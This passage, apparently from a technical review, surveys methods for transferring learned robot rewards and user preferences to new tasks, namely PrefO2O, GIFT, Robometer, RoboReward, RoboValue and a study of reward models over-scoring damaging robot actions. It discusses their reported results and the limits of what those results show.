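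Suppose that 80% of people who mind coffee above a laptop also mind a watering can above a router, compared with 30% of everyone else. In the earlier example, one choice of path B raised the probability that the user minds the laptop from 0.50 to 0.69. It therefore raises the probability that the user minds the router from 0.55 to 0.65. If the percentage were the same in both groups, the robot could learn nothing about the router from any number of such choices.

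The percentages must come from outside the coffee task. A designer can in effect assume them, for example by writing one feature for liquids above electronics and giving it the same weight in both tasks. A program can instead estimate them from many earlier tasks or get them from a language model. SIRL and the context-calibrated features let a robot reuse what people taught it about features, but people still have to provide the weights for each new reward.

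### Starting from the rewards for earlier tasks

An early attempt to learn the link from data was *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022). It uses meta-learning, which trains a network on a set of tasks so that it can learn the next one quickly. If Lᵢ(θ) measures how badly a reward network with parameters θ fits the comparisons for task i, one small correction gives

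θᵢ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ),

where α is the size of the step. The program looks for a starting point θ from which the corrected networks all fit further comparisons from their own tasks. If people dislike jerky movement in every task but the best height differs from one task to another, a good starting network already penalises jerkiness and needs only a few answers about height.

"Few" is relative. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *PrefO2O* that the method needs roughly ten thousand comparisons from ten earlier tasks, then hundreds or thousands more for the new one. Their competing method, also called PrefO2O, needs no human answers about the new task.

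PrefO2O assumes that the old and new tasks belong to one family, such as robot manipulation, in which people's preferences share some structure. For example, people may favour a direct approach and a steady grip whether the robot is closing a drawer or stacking blocks. The program starts with 100 human comparisons for each earlier task and trains three networks together. An encoder turns each clip into a short list of numbers, z. Robots differ in their joints and sensors, so each task can have its own input layer, but all tasks share the layers that follow. For each comparison, the program subtracts one clip's list from the other's, which removes much of what the clips share, such as the drawer both show.

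Another network compresses these differences. It is trained to give the compressed differences a similar average and spread across tasks, while keeping enough information to predict which clip the person chose. The last network computes a reward from z.

On the new task, the robot learns by trial and error with PEBBLE, starting from the encoder and reward network it already has. Instead of asking a person to compare its clips, the program generates the answers itself:

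1. Take pairs of clips from the robot's own attempts and encode the difference within each pair.
2. Match these differences with the ones from earlier tasks, using a technique called optimal transport. It looks for new and old pairs that have similar positions relative to the other pairs in their own sets.
3. Let the matched old pairs vote on which new clip is better, with stronger matches counting for more.
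4. Train the reward network on the result, giving less weight to doubtful answers.

Suppose a new pair matches three old pairs with strengths of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. People preferred the first clip in the two stronger matches and the second clip in the weakest, so the first clip gets 0.9 of the vote. The program multiplies this share by exp(−e), where e measures how unfamiliar the new pair is compared with the average old pair. The answer then has a weight of 0.33 when e = 1 and 0.04 when e = 3.

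Wang and colleagues tested PrefO2O on eight simulated tasks, usually with two or three earlier tasks to learn from. It did better than the earlier transfer methods and roughly matched agents trained on the true reward or on comparisons answered using that reward. When the earlier tasks involved a different robot, its performance fell by 5 to 15 percentage points. On a real arm, policies trained in simulation stacked cubes in 7 of 10 attempts and put an object in a container in 6 of 10. PEARL, an earlier method that matches raw states and actions, succeeded in 2 and 1 of 10 attempts, respectively.

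The few-shot method did poorly in these tests, where it had only 100 comparisons for each earlier task and 100 for the new one. The tests show that it fails with little data, but they don't show that PrefO2O would beat it with the amount of data the few-shot method was designed for.

To find out what the tasks shared, Wang and colleagues examined how preferred clips differed from rejected ones in the compressed representation. The difference was most strongly associated with progress towards the object, less with a direct path, and least with smooth movement. One pair of sweeping clips matched a pair of window-closing clips because the clips within each pair differed in how efficiently the arm approached. Another sweeping pair matched a door-opening pair because the clips within each differed in whether the gripper engaged the object.

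Almost everyone wants a robot to reach the object and grasp it. The experiments mainly measured success rates and, for walking, total reward, so they show that earlier comparisons can help a robot complete a related task, but they do not test whether one person's unusual tastes carry over. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the method may not work when a preference depends on a kind of behaviour absent from the earlier tasks. If nobody had compared motions near electronics, the matching would have no data relevant to the router.

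### Treating a new object like a familiar one

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to supply the missing fact that laptops and routers are both electronics. The robot first fits a linear reward to demonstrations with a few training objects, and this reward doesn't change afterwards.

The program then gives GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, two sets of motions from the same scenes. One set contains the demonstrations, and the other comes from an ordinary controller, such as one that takes the shortest path. Both are described by named measurements, such as the gripper's distance to each object, and the program prompts GPT-4o for a goal that would explain the difference. A useful answer is general, such as "avoid liquids near water-sensitive electronics", rather than specific to coffee and the laptop.

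When the robot meets new objects, the program asks the language model which training object, if any, has the same role under that goal. An object with no counterpart becomes a "distractor". If f(ξ′) is the new trajectory with the familiar objects substituted and all positions unchanged, its reward is

R̃(ξ′) = R(f(ξ′)).

This can avoid the excessive caution described earlier, when a worst-case planner made the same detour round a phone as round a paper napkin. Suppose the language model matches the phone to the laptop, which has a weight of −2 per second. The straight one-metre path, which spends half a second above the phone, now scores −2.0, while the 1.5-metre path round it scores −1.5, so the robot takes the detour. If the object is a napkin and the language model classifies it as a distractor, the straight path scores −1.0, so the robot takes it.

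Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated tasks: placing a mug, sweeping items away from a spill, packing a backpack and storing things in a drawer. They measured how often each method's reward scored the better of two trajectories higher, counting ties as half. GIFT improved on the next-best method by 20% in the backpack and drawer tasks and by 7% in the other two. The alternatives matched objects by appearance, by similarity of description, or with a language model that was not given the inferred goal. When the goal was to pack art supplies, matching by appearance or wording could confuse a paintbrush with a toothbrush and miss modelling clay.

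The paper describes the test as covering more than 50 unseen objects, but elsewhere gives "over 50" as the total before the split into training and test sets. Any one task therefore probably had fewer unseen objects. In a smaller test with a real arm, the method correctly favoured packing the clay and storing a phone over packing or storing the other objects.

These results depend on several assumptions. The program received the name of every object, whereas a real robot would have to recognise objects from its cameras. The simulated preferences came from a known reward. The language model must also infer a goal at the right level of generality, and GIFT has no way to ask for clarification when it is unsure. Amin and colleagues prove that a substitution causes little error if objects the method treats as similar have similar rewards. But the language model makes yes-or-no judgements, so this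 condition amounts to assuming that its matches are right. Matching a phone to a laptop would be wrong, for example, if the user avoids the laptop because its hot exhaust warms an iced coffee.

Most of the tests also changed the objects and layout within a task, so they tested transfer to new scenes. They support using a language model to extend a known preference to new objects, but not using one to work out what someone wants in an unrelated task.

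### Learning to recognise progress

A more ambitious approach is to train one reward model for robot manipulation in general. The model takes in a video and a written instruction, and outputs how much progress the robot has made on the task. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) trains such a model on more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, together with videos of people. It starts from Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model already trained on large amounts of images and text.

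For a successful demonstration with T frames, the training target for frame t is t/T, so the halfway point of the video counts as half the task. This is a rough measure, because a robot may spend half its time lining up a grasp, but it needs no human labels. Failed attempts are harder to label. If the arm carries a cup most of the way and then drops it, nobody can say exactly what score each frame should get, but a successful delivery is clearly better than the drop.

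Robometer therefore also learns from comparisons, which a program constructs in several ways:

- A successful attempt beats a failed one at the same task, and an attempt with a higher progress score beats one with a lower score.
- A video of the requested task beats a video of a different task.
- A video played forwards beats one that the program has partly rewound, so that the robot seems to undo its work.

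Some of the progress scores came from human evaluators in RoboArena, an earlier project for testing robots, but Liang and colleagues collected no new comparisons from people. The comparisons also affect the reward less directly than in Christiano and colleagues' method. One output of the network predicts progress and another predicts which video is better. Comparisons improve the progress scores only because the two outputs share a network.

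Liang and colleagues measured the effect on 976 new trajectories from three institutions, recorded in unfamiliar scenes and partly with robots absent from the training data. They compared pairs of trajectories from the same task with different outcomes, such as a success and a failure. The rank correlation in the table is the share of pairs that the model ordered correctly minus the share it ordered incorrectly.

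| Training | Rank correlation | Correlation with time in successful videos | Score gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| Progress labels and comparisons | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| The same, with failed attempts added | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| All of these, with a different network in place of the pretrained one | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.02 |

If there were no ties, the first three correlations would mean that 66%, 77% and 82% of pairs were in the right order, and the last would mean that barely more than half were. The correlation with time hardly changed between the first three versions because they all gave rising scores to successful videos. The difference between them appeared only in tests that included failures.

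The drop to 0.01 suggests that the vision-language model's earlier training matters a great deal. But the replacement network also had a different design and about 500 million parameters instead of four billion, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of that training.

Robometer's comparisons are about outcomes, which limits what it can learn about preferences. Path A over the laptop and path B round it both deliver the cup. Both are successful demonstrations with a final progress score of 1, so the program never compares them. The progress labels also rise from 0 to 1 along each path. Nothing in this training would teach the model which path a particular user prefers. The comparisons reflect a judgement almost everyone shares, that finishing the task is better than failing.

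### Other robots, other rooms and altered instructions

Even at scoring task completion, a general reward model can be much more accurate on some robots than on others. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two models to score videos of whole attempts from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Most of their videos showed successes, so they created failures by pairing some videos with instructions that the robot had not carried out and cutting others short. These constructed failures were important for generalisation. Without them, the smaller model's average error across the benchmark rose from 0.845 to 1.450 points, although its error on RoboArena videos hardly changed.

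The larger model had the lowest average error of the 22 tested, at 0.665 points, but its error was 1.394 on one set of videos of a two-armed robot. The error of GPT-5, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2025, ranged from 0.283 on one set to 1.366 on another. A model's average error is therefore a poor guide to how well it will score a particular robot in a particular room.

Lee and colleagues then used the larger model's scores to train a real robot arm on two tasks in settings that the reward model had not seen. The arm's success rate at picking up a toy monkey and putting it on a towel rose from 5% to 50%, compared with 75% when a person provided the rewards. For opening a drawer, it rose from 10% to 80%, compared with 90%. Each figure comes from 20 attempts. In their separate simulations, more accurate reward models generally produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. This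 is more encouraging than the results for language models.

Liang and colleagues compared Robometer and RoboReward by using each to improve a robot policy that already succeeded 20% of the time. After at most 45 minutes of training, the policy succeeded 85% of the time with Robometer and 55% with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object. On a two-stage task, success reached 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. These results show that a reward model can be useful on a task without new preference data. But training was short and started from a policy that already had some skill, so the robot had less chance to find behaviour that the model scored too highly than if it had trained from scratch.

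*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark that separately measures several abilities that an average can hide. It includes recordings of 35 two-armed tasks under standard conditions, then with another robot, and then with different backgrounds, lighting and clutter. One test measures how often successful attempts get higher final scores than failed ones, which would happen half the time with random scores.

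A harder test pairs the video of a successful attempt with the real instruction and four altered versions, which change the object, the action, the placement or a constraint. The model passes only if it gives the video a higher reward under the real instruction than under any of the altered ones. A model that ranked the five instructions at random would pass about 20% of the time.

The table gives some of the results as percentages. Each cell shows three scores, for standard conditions, another robot and different surroundings, in that order. Flora is a reward model that learned to grade partial outcomes and individual steps, and GPT-6.1 Sol is a general-purpose OpenAI model. ProcVLM is a reward model that the researchers adapted with one demonstration per task.

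| Model | Success scored above failure | Real instruction scored above all four altered ones |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 81 / 85 / 79 | 29 / 29 / 20 |
| Flora | 90 / 92 / 90 | 70 / 68 / 70 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90 / 90 / 89 | 47 / 38 / 41 |
| ProcVLM, one demonstration | 83 / 84 / 72 | 51 / 45 / 39 |

Robometer recognised success well under all three conditions. It also distinguished one task from another well, scoring 82% under standard conditions. But when the altered instructions differed only in a detail, its score in different surroundings was no better than random ranking. It was weakest on objects, and under standard conditions it preferred the real instruction to one with a changed object in only 54% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Flora did better, so this is not a general limit of reward models. Liu and colleagues think Flora's training on task steps explains the difference.

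ProcVLM's demonstrations came from the standard conditions, so the other robot and surroundings were new to it. Different surroundings reduced its scores on both tests. The other three models in the table received no demonstrations from the benchmark, so their steady scores are weaker evidence of transfer. Robometer's training data included recordings from AgiBot's robots, and the standard robot for the real-world tasks was also made by AgiBot.

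RoboReward scored only 31% on telling success from failure, partly because it gives whole-number scores and the test counts ties as wrong. Its result is not directly comparable with Robometer's.

The altered constraints are the part of *RoboValue* closest to a preference about how to do a task. If the user writes "carry the cup to the coaster without passing over the laptop", path A no longer completes the instruction, and a model that detects completion should penalise it. Flora ranked the real instruction above one with an altered constraint in 99% of cases, and Robometer in 72%. Writing constraints into the instruction is a promising way to communicate preferences that people can put into words, but it does not help with preferences they can only recognise on sight, such as what makes a good backflip.

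Liu and colleagues give credit to models that give a step the same value in every valid order. This makes sense for judging whether a task is complete, since a table is set whether the plates or the glasses come first. But the robot in Narcomey and colleagues' study tried to learn which order the user wanted.

### Behaviour that looks like progress

People also care about damage and carelessness during a task, even when the instruction does not mention them. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compared three leading reward models with the judgements of RoboArena's evaluators, who watched robots attempt the same task and scored each attempt from 0 to 100. The models were ReWiND, which learns from successful and rewound videos; GVL, which prompts a general-purpose model (here GPT-5) to estimate progress; and Robo-Dopamine, a vision-language model trained to predict progress. The comparison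 did not include Robometer or RoboReward.

The models put 72% to 77% of pairs of videos in the same order as the evaluators when the task was picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% when it involved using a tool, such as wiping a whiteboard. Guessing would give 50%. Tian and colleagues ranked the videos by adding up the model's scores for every frame, which can favour slow attempts if the videos differ in length. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from the ranking method.

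Individual videos show mistakes that the models missed. In one, a robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave high scores because the lid was getting closer to the table. In another, a robot poured nuts from a cup and spilled some outside the plate, while the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising. As in the feeding experiment by Tien and colleagues, the models had learned a pattern that usually accompanies success and kept rewarding it when it no longer indicated success.

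Tian and colleagues argue that developers need far more recordings of bad behaviour, which most robot datasets leave out. To test this, they added examples of failure to the prompt for GVL. Written descriptions made little difference, but videos of real failures improved agreement with the evaluators by about 8% on simple tasks. On the hardest tasks, agreement improved by about 10% only when the prompt also showed how the score should change from frame to frame. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the experiment does not show that learning about failures in one task helps with another.

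Vision-language models have probably seen many accidents in their original training data, but Tian and colleagues reply that those accidents rarely involve robots and do not come with scores from people. The over-rewarding may also occur because cameras miss forces, sounds and touch, though that can't be the whole explanation, because people judged these attempts correctly without such information. Another option is to write precise rules for the events that matter, such as a collision with the bowl. Tian and colleagues think it would be hard to write rules for every situation in the open world, but that written rules and learned rewards could complement each other. A similar combination solved the problem with itch scratching.

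### Finishing the task and doing it the user's way

There is much stronger evidence that reward models can recognise when a robot has completed a new task than that they can tell how a particular person wants it done. Robometer and RoboReward can both help a robot learn a task that is new to them. PrefO2O comes closer to reusing human preferences, but its success rates do not show whether the 100 comparisons for each task captured anything beyond what everybody agrees on. The RoboArena evaluators judged quality as well as completion, and the models agreed with them least on the tasks where quality was hardest to see.

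A direct test would train a model on one person's preferences in several tasks and then use it to predict that person's choices in another. The participants would need to differ in their preferences. If 80% of users would send the watering can round the router, a model that always predicts the detour is right 80% of the time without using any information about the individual. The other 20% are the informative cases, so the test should measure whether their earlier answers about coffee, cupboards or cutlery improve the model's predictions about them over that default. None of these studies included such a test.
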